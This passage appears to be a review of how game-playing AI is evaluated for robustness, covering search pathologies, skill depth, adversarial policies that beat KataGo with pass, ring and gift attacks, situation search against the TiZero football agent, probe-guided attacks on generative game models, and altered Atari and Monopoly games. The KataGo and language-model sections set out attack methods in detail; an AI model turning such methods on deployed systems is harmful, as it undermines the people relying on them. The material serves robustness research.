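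Chance and hidden information can cause a similar problem. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022), a paper on a program for Pokémon battles, reports that looking too far ahead makes the program's decisions worse, because each extra turn requires guessing the opponent's choice, the hidden properties of the opponent's Pokémon and the random numbers. The program still has to look ahead some distance, so the designers had to find the best depth.

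### Search traps

Go programs needed another method because nobody had a fast, reliable way to estimate who was winning. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), early Monte Carlo programs played random moves to the end of the game and counted the wins. The breakthrough was Monte Carlo tree search, which combined these random games with a search that spends more time on promising moves. Because it judges a move by its average result, it can miss a single reply that makes the move lose.

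*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) calls such a move a *search trap*. A level-5 trap lets the opponent force a win within five moves, counting both sides. If the opponent has 30 legal moves each turn and only one works, random play finds the opponent's three winning moves once in 27,000 tries on average. The tree search gradually shifts towards the better replies and would eventually find the win, but it may run out of time first.

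Monte Carlo tree search barely distinguished a level-5 trap from the move it ranked highest, scoring them −0.066 and −0.056 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1. Ramanujan and colleagues then started the search inside the trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed to find the forced loss. The score still stayed above −0.15. The program spent nearly 70% of its effort on positions beyond the point where the game should have ended.

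Traps are common in chess. In 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions after 47 moves (counting both sides) contained a trap of level 5 or less. Such sudden losses are unlikely in Go, where territory builds up over the whole board, which helps explain why sampling-based search succeeded there first. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), sampling-based search did badly at chess against a shallow minimax search, even with good estimates of positions. AlphaZero later combined this kind of search with a trained neural network and played superhuman chess, so good enough guidance can overcome the weakness.

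More search can also harm Monte Carlo methods. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) prove this for games in which every inferior move loses, even when the program estimates each position perfectly. The proof assumes that the program spreads its search extremely widely, but their experiments show the effect under a range of more ordinary conditions. Some chess positions are close to those in the games they studied. In 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed who was winning.

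A disruptive rule that creates traps can therefore be a good test of skill. A player who looks in the right place will avoid them, and a program's failures show which kind of search it lacks.

### What separates strong players from weak ones

Game researchers use *skill depth*, or strategic depth, to mean how much room a game gives players to improve. In *Depth in Strategic Games* (2017), Lantz and colleagues describe a ladder of strategies, which *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) uses to compare three kinds of game. In some games, players quickly learn a simple winning strategy and have nothing left to discover. In others, good strategies exist but are too hard for anyone to learn. A deep game rewards players at every stage between these extremes.

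One way to measure a game's depth is to find the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 Elo points. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) notes that the result depends on which players you include, and that some silly games, such as comparing who was born first, are very deep by this definition.

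Changes that require no new thinking also affect the measure of game depth, which is the length of a chain of players who each win 60% of games against the next. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, a forum post, describes "coin-chess", in which a three-sided coin gives the win to one player, gives it to the other, or makes them play chess. A player needs to win 80% of chess games to win 60% of coin-chess games, so each link requires a gap of about 240 Elo points and the chain is less than a third as long as in chess. In "deca-chess", the winner is whoever wins more of ten chess games, which makes the chain longer. The measure is still useful for comparing a game with its altered version, as long as the same players play both.

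A single ranking leaves out cycles in which players beat each other, as in rock, paper, scissors. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy combine a ranking with such cycles in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents ranked strength, and width represents the number of styles at that level that form cycles. The top is narrow at both ends and widest in the middle because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone.

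The researchers tested the idea on nine games. In most of these, they played about a thousand versions of search programs against each other, including some that tried to lose. All nine games showed the expected pattern, in which circles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) are most common at middling skill. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Some artificial games lack it. In Blotto, which game theorists use to study how to divide forces between battlefields, the number of styles a player has to mix keeps growing as play improves.

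Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that the circles can be enormous. Suppose each player can send n bits through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Two programs could use their opening moves to signal which of 2ⁿ strategies each is following, look up which one is supposed to win, and play to that result. Any pattern of wins and losses between those strategies is therefore possible, including a single circle containing all of them. This argument gives a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in Go. Nobody would seriously play most of them, but a rule that keeps the result open for longer leaves more room for circles.

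Training is also harder to judge when strategies beat each other in a circle, because a program can keep beating its previous version without getting any better. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated a learner that kept a group of strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through strategies. Large enough groups reached the best strategies in almost all of the real games, but no group was large enough in a purely circular game.

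### The cost of noise

Suppose the better of two players wins a share p of the games and there are no draws. The number of games at which the expected lead over an even score equals the 95% margin of error is

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)².

This gives about 96 games for a player who wins 60% and about 9,600 for one who wins 51%. Even then, the better player's score will exceed the margin only about half the time. An evaluator needs roughly twice as many games to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

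A disruptive rule can add so much luck that differences in skill become expensive to measure. If luck decides nine games in ten, a player who would otherwise win 60% of games wins only 51%, and detecting that smaller advantage takes about 100 times as many matches. At about $9.50 per match, the average in the ranking by Plomecka and colleagues, comparing two models would then cost around $91,000 instead of $900.

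If a rule removed all advantage from skill, no number of games would be enough to tell a stronger player from a weaker one. Every policy would score the game's value on average against every opponent, and so have zero exploitability. By that measure, a program that moves at random would be perfectly robust. A designer therefore can't claim both that a game leaves nothing to skill and that AI is bad at it. To test robustness, a rule has to make one skill, such as remembering openings, less useful while still rewarding another, such as working out a new position.

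### Checks for a new game

A league of copies that search to different depths is a good first check, but it is conclusive only if the deeper searchers win more often. In Pearl's game with fourteen moves left, an evaluator who tried every depth up to twelve might conclude that planning is useless, even though the program always chooses correctly at depth thirteen. Evaluators should therefore include a version of the game small enough for a program to search to the end. They should also try both minimax and Monte Carlo search, since traps can defeat one and not the other. If complete search does no better than random play in the small version, players' choices probably matter little under the rule.

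The next check is whether training helps. Because of the circles, evaluators should measure progress against a fixed, varied set of opponents, including a random player and some that the program never faced in training. If training fails but complete search finds winning moves, the game rewards a skill that the training method can't learn. Evaluators also need human players, since *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth* (2019) suggests looking for games that people find easy and programs play poorly, which probably reveal limits in current AI techniques.

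Finally, evaluators can run the league twice and see whether the rankings repeat. If one player wins 60% of its games against another, two sets of 96 games will put them in the same order about 96% of the time. If it wins only 51%, the order will repeat about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Evaluators can also remove one style of opponent and rank the rest again to see how much the order depends on circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They should also run the same league on the original game, because if the ranking fails to repeat there too, the failure is not evidence about the new rule.

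## Experiments that search for a strong player's weaknesses

Researchers can also keep a game's rules unchanged and search for opponents or situations that make a strong player fail. One way is to train an *adversarial policy*, a player whose only purpose is to beat one particular program. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues did this with simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player contests by playing against themselves. An adversary could often win by provoking small changes in the victim's movements. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, point out that the robots performed below human level, so they may have been vulnerable because they weren't very good.

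The board game Go was a harder test, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

### How to train an adversary

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

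Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the numbers inside it. This is called gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has it. They also kept the victim frozen, so it learned nothing from its losses. The training went as follows:

1. The adversary starts with a random network, which encourages it to explore instead of imitating good play.
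2. It plays games against the victim. The researchers train it only on its own turns, so that it learns to beat the victim and not to copy it.
3. When the adversary looks ahead, it uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. A program that trains against itself can assume that its opponent thinks as it does, but here that assumption would be wrong.
4. The first victim is an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the adversary's win rate passes a threshold, the researchers switch to a later version or give the victim more visits.

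A random network loses almost every game at first, so the results alone would teach it little. KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, which it can learn even from lost games.

A better version of KataGo would beat the original without revealing a specific weakness. The researchers therefore looked for a circle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary. They also recorded how much computation the attack needed.

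### The pass and the ring

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19×19, and try to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It claimed one corner and left a few stones scattered across KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary passed in reply, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, KataGo got no points for an area that still contained enemy stones. Training the adversary took 20 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the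 result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

When they repeated the training against this patched version, the new adversary found a weakness unrelated to passing. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside. It fills the last empty point beside the ring and captures it, which decides the game. An amateur would easily avoid this by capturing the small group inside first. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

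The ring attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original version and 95.7% of 1,052 against the patched one. At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues won 65% of games against an AlphaZero-type program with 800 visits.

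The ring adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. Its results stopped improving with deeper search beyond 600 visits. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14% of KataGo's training and Tseng and colleagues later estimated at 10%.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers an explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later experiments. Rings rarely appear when KataGo plays itself, so it has few examples to learn from, and what it learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over well enough. Rings also vary greatly in size, in how many empty points they touch and in whether the group inside can survive, and an adversary needs to find only one kind that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

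### Other programs and human players

The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It had not trained against either program, and it still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. Both programs are superhuman, so a player that loses to amateurs would normally have almost no chance against them.

People copied the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits. Other people have used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

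For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two extra stones in a match against KataGo in July 2026. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin won 2–1, concentrating on territory and avoiding aggressive fighting in the deciding game. Two stones are worth about 18 points, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin asked for them because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". KataGo is still stronger than the best human by ordinary standards, yet a much weaker player who knew KataGo's weakness could give it nine stones and win.

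Shin was also vulnerable to unfamiliar moves. In the first game, which Shin lost, KataGo's second move was so unusual that Shin said it made a month of preparation useless, though the move may have set KataGo back by about a point.

### Three defences

The obvious defence is to train the program on the positions it misjudges. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from hand-written ring positions, and later added other kinds as players found them. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original adversary in 94.1% of games without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. With 32 visits, it won all 50 games. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

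Training on known positions had cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%, but Tseng and colleagues raised it to 92% by training the adversary further, using 8% of the computing that the defence had used. The winning strategy differed only slightly from the old one. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Another adversary then won 75% of games against the May 2024 version playing with 4,096 visits.

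They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one back, but Go's *superko* rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position, so the adversary saves a group that was effectively dead. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits, eight times what the researchers consider enough for superhuman play. In his comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that changing the superko rule does not change the network's predictions in these positions. The same arrangement of stones is usually harmless, so the network may have learned to ignore a rule that almost never matters.

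The second defence was a longer series of attacks and repairs. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's practice games were against the adversary, and the rest were against itself. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary.

The final version still lost to new adversaries. One that began from an early stage of the original attack and never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. This attack took less than 5% of the computing used to produce the final version, including KataGo's original training, and about a fifth of the computing used for the nine rounds alone.

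The repairs also seem to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. When both had 4,096 visits, the original version won 66% of games against the repaired one, a gap of about 115 Elo points.

The third defence replaced the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, so it seemed plausible that it had trouble recognising a large ring. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates that this program is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But an adversary adapted to it won 78% of games even when the program had 65,536 visits. The original adversary, without extra training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

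The result rules out convolutional networks as the only cause. It is weaker evidence that attacking transformers takes little compute, because the program itself was trained for only 563 GPU-days and adapting the adversary took 409, nearly three quarters as much.

Mixing convolutional and transformer layers seems to help against the known attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with one that alternates the two kinds of layer. In 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original adversary won 70.4% of its games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. The mixed network handled those rings better, but a new adversary might find others that it misjudges, as happened with KataGo.

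### Why a clean record proves so little

The adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92% without any change to the victim. The victim already had the weakness when it was winning every game, but the old adversary couldn't exploit it.

A player's exploitability is how far an opponent can push its average score below what it would get if both sides played perfectly. If a win is worth one point, a loss is worth nothing and the players alternate colours, perfect play gives each side an average of 0.5. The victim scored 1 point a game against the old adversary, which is compatible with perfect play. It scored 0.08 against the new one, so its exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5.

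Playing more games against the old adversary wouldn't have revealed this. If a program wins 50 games out of 50, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the opponent's true win rate is below about 6%. After 5,000 straight wins, that limit falls to about 0.06%. But both limits apply only to the opponent that played those games, and an attacker chooses the next opponent because it does better than the last one.

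Testing against a larger pool of known adversaries doesn't solve the problem either. After nine rounds of repairs, KataGo was good at beating all the earlier adversaries in the series, but a new one still won 81% of games against it.

Even a new attack can fail against a vulnerable system. Three of the nine adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they were supposed to beat, which made those versions look safer than the others. But the final adversary beat all of those versions. The researchers concluded that the three adversaries had done badly because they got stuck during training, not because their victims were more robust.

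A clean record is therefore stronger evidence of robustness if the evaluator trains new adversaries after the defence is finished, and reports how many they tried and how much computing they used. It still wouldn't guarantee that the player has no weaknesses, but readers could judge how thorough the search was.

### Three definitions of robustness

A program as complex as KataGo is bound to have some weaknesses, so Tseng and colleagues propose three more practical standards.

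*Human robustness* means not making serious mistakes that a person would avoid. The test for it involves a hypothetical observer who knows everything about a game and can hand control to a person of ordinary skill at any point. The person doesn't know what would have happened otherwise. The program fails if the person would consistently and intentionally do much better than it would. Every version of KataGo tested failed, because even an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time.

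*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. If C(σ) is the computing needed to train an adversary σ, the robustness of a program π at level p is

R(π, p) = min { C(σ) : σ beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games }.

The adversary is not allowed more computing per move than the program. Since nobody can try every training method, a successful attack gives only an upper limit on R. For example, one adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 KataGo with 65,536 visits. Training that adversary took 3,671 GPU-days, about 9% of the compute used to train KataGo, so this is the upper limit on R when p is 0.44.

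*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly a program overcomes an attack as its search time increases, compared with how quickly it improves against a copy of itself whose search time stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the attack than against the copy, the program isn't robust in this sense.

The table shows how the adversaries' win rates change as the victim gets more visits.

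| Victim | Adversary | With less search | With more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another retrained ring attack | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
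| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

More search always helps the victim, but by very different amounts. Eight times as many visits almost eliminated the fresh adversary's wins, while the original KataGo lost most of its games even with 10 million visits. At that setting, one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wu suggests that search counters the gift attack more easily because KataGo has to look only two or three moves ahead to detect the problem.

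When the victim searches longer, attacks also take more computing to develop, because each practice game takes longer to play. In the experiment with the fresh adversary, quadrupling the victim's visits from 256 to 1,024 slightly more than quadrupled the computing needed. A low win rate at high visits may therefore be partly due to the attacker's limited computing budget.

### Searching for situations instead of opponents

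Another way to find weaknesses is to search for situations where a program plays badly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) does this with TiZero, a program that controls ten players in a simulated eleven-a-side football match. TiZero had trained for 45 days and was the best program at the game. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), presents the method alongside other ways to train and test robust agents.

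The search needs other programs for comparison. The researchers used 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that came with the game. They wanted situations in which one of these programs would do better than TiZero. For each situation, they calculated

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

V is +1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if neither does. The first term is the reference program's result against TiZero, and the second is the result when TiZero takes the reference program's place. A positive regret means the reference program handled the situation better than TiZero did.

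The search begins with random positions for the ball and players. It divides the pitch into 160 areas and saves the worst situation so far for each combination of ball location and reference program, which gives up to 8,160 situations. At each step, it picks a saved situation, moves the players and ball slightly, and plays the new situation four times. If the average regret is higher than that of the situation saved for the same location and program, the new one replaces it. Keeping separate records prevents the search from finding the same mistake over and over.

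TiZero did slightly better than the reference programs on average in random situations, but a reference program did better in about 90% of the situations that the search saved. In about 70% of the saved situations, a reference program scored against TiZero within 128 time steps, about 4% of a full match.

Recordings of these situations revealed several tactical mistakes that a list of match results wouldn't show. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its players also sprinted all the time, and three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball.

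The percentages probably overstate TiZero's weaknesses slightly, because the search keeps the highest of many scores, each based on only four attempts, and some of those will be high by luck. Evaluators can correct for this by replaying the saved situations. The method can also miss mistakes that all 51 reference programs share, and 48 of them were earlier versions of TiZero.

Searching for opponents and situations separately may not be enough. In another chapter, Samvelyan tested programs for laser tag and car racing against different opponents in 16 random environments. Pairing the opponent and the environment that each caused the most trouble on average didn't produce the worst result. Some weaknesses appear only with a particular opponent in a particular environment.

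### Attacks on language models

Researchers have done less of this work with language models that play games. The opponent in Foster's matching-pennies experiment was a very simple adversary that always repeated one action. An adversary that learned over many games and changed its actions might gain more.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on models that generate a game's moves one after another, as a chatbot generates words. The attacker plays only legal moves and tries to make the model reply with an illegal one. One version uses the model's probabilities to pick the move after which an illegal reply is most likely. Another uses a *probe*, a small program that extracts the model's representation of the board from its internal activity, and picks the move that makes this representation least accurate. A third plays the move to which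 the model assigns the lowest probability, to lead it into unfamiliar positions. Comparing these attacks with random legal moves shows whether choosing moves carefully makes the model fail more often.

These attacks test whether a model keeps track of the board, but a model can do that and still play badly. The chess model of Mészáros and colleagues did so in unusual positions. Counting only illegal moves would miss most such mistakes.

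Cost is another obstacle. Even if the adversary cost nothing to run, which would halve the average price of a match in the ranking by Plomecka and colleagues, 10,000 practice matches would cost about $47,500.

### What an attacker needs

Training the Go adversaries required unlimited games against a copy of the victim that never changed. Companies can make this harder by limiting how many games a user plays or by updating a program when it starts to lose. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing defences that adapt during an attack. But an attacker can practise on one program and use the same strategy against another, as the human players did. The football search needs less access, because it only involves placing the players and observing what TiZero does.

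Attacks also go out of date. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024, and KataGo has continued to train since then. Their results don't show how often a new adversary would beat the 2026 version, but earlier repairs have repeatedly failed, which is a reason not to assume it is safe.

Ordinary opponents may never provoke these failures. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring or the early pass before their attack. The weakness may hardly matter to someone who uses KataGo to review normal games, but it matters much more when an opponent has a reason to look for it. Once the method is public, others can use it without repeating the search.

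The Go adversaries started from an empty board and made only legal moves, so a real opponent can reach every position in which they won. The football search moves players directly to new places, and some of the situations it finds might never arise in a match. To judge how serious these weaknesses are, researchers would need to look for similar situations in full matches or train an opponent to create them.

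## Experiments that change a familiar game

Attackers test a program by changing its opponent. Researchers can also change the game itself, but the program may then score lower only because the new game is harder.

### Making Atari games easier

One way to test whether a player understands a game is to make the game easier. A player that understands it should do at least as well as before, so difficulty can't explain a lower score. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used this idea to build HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations of old Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in a game's memory while the game runs.

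In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to match the ball's height, so a program can learn to return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle. Earlier research found that some programs did this. Maps of the parts of the screen that influenced a program's choices had not revealed the shortcut, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. HackAtari freezes the opponent whenever the ball is travelling towards the program, so the height of the opponent's paddle no longer tracks the ball's.

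In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and any car that hits the chicken knocks it back. HackAtari can stop all the cars, which makes crossing trivial.

The researchers tested six kinds of program that play from the screen image on 17 games and 32 variations. (The paper gives the number of variations as 30 at one point, but its full list has 32.) The programs had learned by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with the game score as the reward. Each had practised only the original games, for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play, and had no further training before the tests. One program, C51, was available for only 12 of the games.

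To check that the variations were easier, the researchers also recruited people online and kept the results of 128 of them. Each person played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played one variation for 15 minutes.

| Player | Pong | Pong, frozen opponent | Freeway | Freeway, stopped cars |
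|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 27 | 0 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 32 | 0 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 31 | 8 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 33 | 0 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | 34 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 33 | 35 |
| Human participants | −15 | −12 | 18 | 36 |
| Random moves | −21 | −21 | 0 | 1 |

A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and a Freeway score counts successful crossings. The programs' averages leave out the best quarter and the worst quarter of games, so a few extreme results don't distort them.

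Freeway gives the clearer result. All six programs beat the participants at the original game. When the cars stopped, four of the programs almost never crossed the road, while the participants doubled their score. In Pong, five programs went from winning to losing heavily, which shows that they depended on the opponent's movements. But the participants lost heavily in both versions, so Pong doesn't show that people play the altered game well.

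### What the human comparison shows

Blüml and colleagues compare players by how much their scores change. If M and M′ are a player's scores in the original and altered games, and R and R′ are the scores of random play, the change is

((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|.

By this formula, DQN's performance in Pong falls by 86% and the participants' rises by 55%, although they finish only three points apart. A large percentage drop can therefore mean that a program has lost a skill the participants never had. In seven of the 15 altered games, at least one program still outscored the average participant. In Breakout, for example, turning the paddle and ball red cut IMPALA's score from 303 to 76, while the participants scored 8 before the change and 10 after.

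The participants improved on 13 of the 15 variations. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. The researchers define a simplification as a change that doesn't lower human scores, so these two variations don't qualify. Even so, the participants' performance in Ms. Pac-Man fell by 37%, while the performance of the five programs that the researchers tested fell by between 67% and 98%.

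The study probably overstates how well people adapt. Everyone played the altered game last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so some of the improvement may come from experience. A second group that played the original game twice would have shown how much of it did. People could also keep learning while they played the altered game, whereas the programs couldn't. With only eight or nine people per game, the averages are also uncertain.

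The researchers also chose the 15 variations partly because most of the programs did badly on them. The comparison therefore shows that programs can fail at easier games, but not how often they would fail at a randomly chosen simplification.

Some of the failures are striking even without the human comparison, because the changes can't plausibly make the games several times harder. In Boxing, all six programs scored between 77 and 99 in the original game and below zero after HackAtari turned their boxer red. In Space Invaders, moving the player's shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475.

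### The programs that coped better

IMPALA stayed above human level on average across the variations, as measured by the scores of professional game testers rather than those of the 128 participants. But its performance fell by more than half on ten of the 15 games in the human study. IMPALA has a more complex neural network than most of the other agents and a different training method, so the results don't show which of these helped.

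Programs that receive a description of the objects on the screen, such as their positions and sizes, generally coped better than those that receive only pixels. SCoBots, which choose their actions with decision trees based on objects, had the smallest overall drop in performance, about 20%. Changes of colour barely affected the object-based programs. In Pong, the score of a version of PPO shown the objects without the background fell only from 18 to 12 when the opponent froze. But most changes to how a game works still caused large drops, so having this information about objects doesn't guarantee that a program has learned how to use it.

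A second Freeway variation also stops the cars, but at the edge of the screen. MDQN's score rose from about zero with the cars stopped elsewhere to 40, its best in any version, while IMPALA's fell from 35 to 11. An evaluator who tried only one of these variations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well either program handles stationary cars.

The cause of a failure is also clearer in some games than in others. Freezing the Pong opponent removes one cue, so it is easy to see what the programs relied on. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her baby but can also score by punching monkeys. When HackAtari removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, the participants' average score rose from 460 to 2,431, while DQN's fell from 9,669 to 19. DQN may have learned to seek out monkeys instead of the baby, or their absence may just have disrupted its play, and the score alone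 isn't enough to tell which.

### Changing Monopoly during a tournament

HackAtari measures how a fixed program copes with a change. Another approach is to change the rules partway through a series of games and see whether the player notices and recovers. In 2019, DARPA, the US defence research agency, started SAIL-ON, a programme to develop AI that can do this. According to an article in The Conversation, a team could build either the players or the environment that tested them, but not both, so nobody could prepare a player for changes they had designed themselves.

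One of the test environments was Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes its simulator, GNOME, which can add dice, move properties around the board or create new kinds of building. In one version, players who pass Go pay a tax instead of collecting $200, so a sensible player keeps some cash in reserve.

Changes that look alike can have different effects. In Monopoly, players can build houses on a property only if they own every property of that colour. Boardwalk and Park Place are the only blue properties. If GNOME turns Boardwalk lime green, its owner can build there without buying Park Place. If it turns both lime green, the game plays as before.

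Researchers can screen out changes that make no difference by first testing them on an ordinary player. In *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023), a change to Monopoly qualifies only if it noticeably raises or lowers a baseline program's win rate. The researchers measured the program's normal results in 20 sets of 10,000 games. This test confirms that a change matters, but a lower win rate could still mean the game has become harder.

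In the SAIL-ON evaluations, the player enters a tournament of, for example, 100 games against three programs with fixed strategies. After a number of games unknown to the developers, the evaluators introduce one change and keep it for the rest of the tournament. The player can't stop to retrain. It has to signal when it detects a change, and the evaluators separately record how often it wins.

### Scoring detection and adaptation

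A tournament counts as a correct detection only if the player reports the change after it happens and never raises a false alarm. A player with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game would fail about 39% of tournaments before a change in game 50. *Detection delay* measures how long the player takes to report the change. *NovPhy* (2023), a test-bed for physical reasoning, counts the altered tasks up to and including the one in which the player reports the change, so the best possible delay is 1.

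Adaptation has measures of its own. *NovelGym* (2024) separates the immediate damage from the eventual recovery. The damage is

I = S(before) − S(just after),

where S is the player's success rate. The recovery is the success rate once performance has settled. A player that drops sharply and recovers completely is different from one that drops slightly and never recovers, although their averages could be the same.

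SAIL-ON's main measure of adaptation divides the player's win rate after the change by a baseline program's win rate before it. A score above 100% means the player did better than the baseline had in the ordinary game. The change may still have lowered the player's own win rate, so readers also need the player's results from before the change.

Detecting a change can be useful even if the program can't adapt to it. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a simulated mission that gives a program one point for success and half a point for recognising a change and aborting. A program that carries on and fails gets nothing. A program that detects a situation it can't handle could also ask a person to take over.

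### What the Monopoly experiments found

In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report an outside evaluation of their Monopoly program. The table compares the program's results in the ordinary game with its results under the changes that the evaluators rated as hard.

| Change | Tournaments with correct detection | Games won | Games won by the best rival |
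|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New kinds of object or action | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Different values, such as rents | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Different layout or colour groups | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The program did not win more often with the kinds of change it was better at detecting. It missed about two thirds of the hard changes to the layout but still won more games than usual. It detected almost half of the new kinds of object or action, yet won only 29% of those games, not much better than the 25% that each of four equal players would average.

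A program can win more often after a change to the game without having adapted to it. Its opponents follow fixed strategies, so a new layout may hurt them more than it hurts the program. Conversely, a program can detect a change but have no effective response to it.

The program's design probably explains some of these results. It doesn't plan many turns ahead, since one roll of the dice can upset a plan. For each possible move, it estimates the value of the resulting position from current rents, prices and dice odds. If a rent changes, the program puts the new figure into the same formula, but that formula may have no term for a new kind of action.

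*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of a later program by some of the same developers. The program predicts the result of each action and compares it with what happens. Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, which is usually $50. The program predicts that the player will have $450 left. If the player has $477 instead, something has changed, so the program tries every fine from $1 to $500, finds that only $23 fits, and updates its rules.

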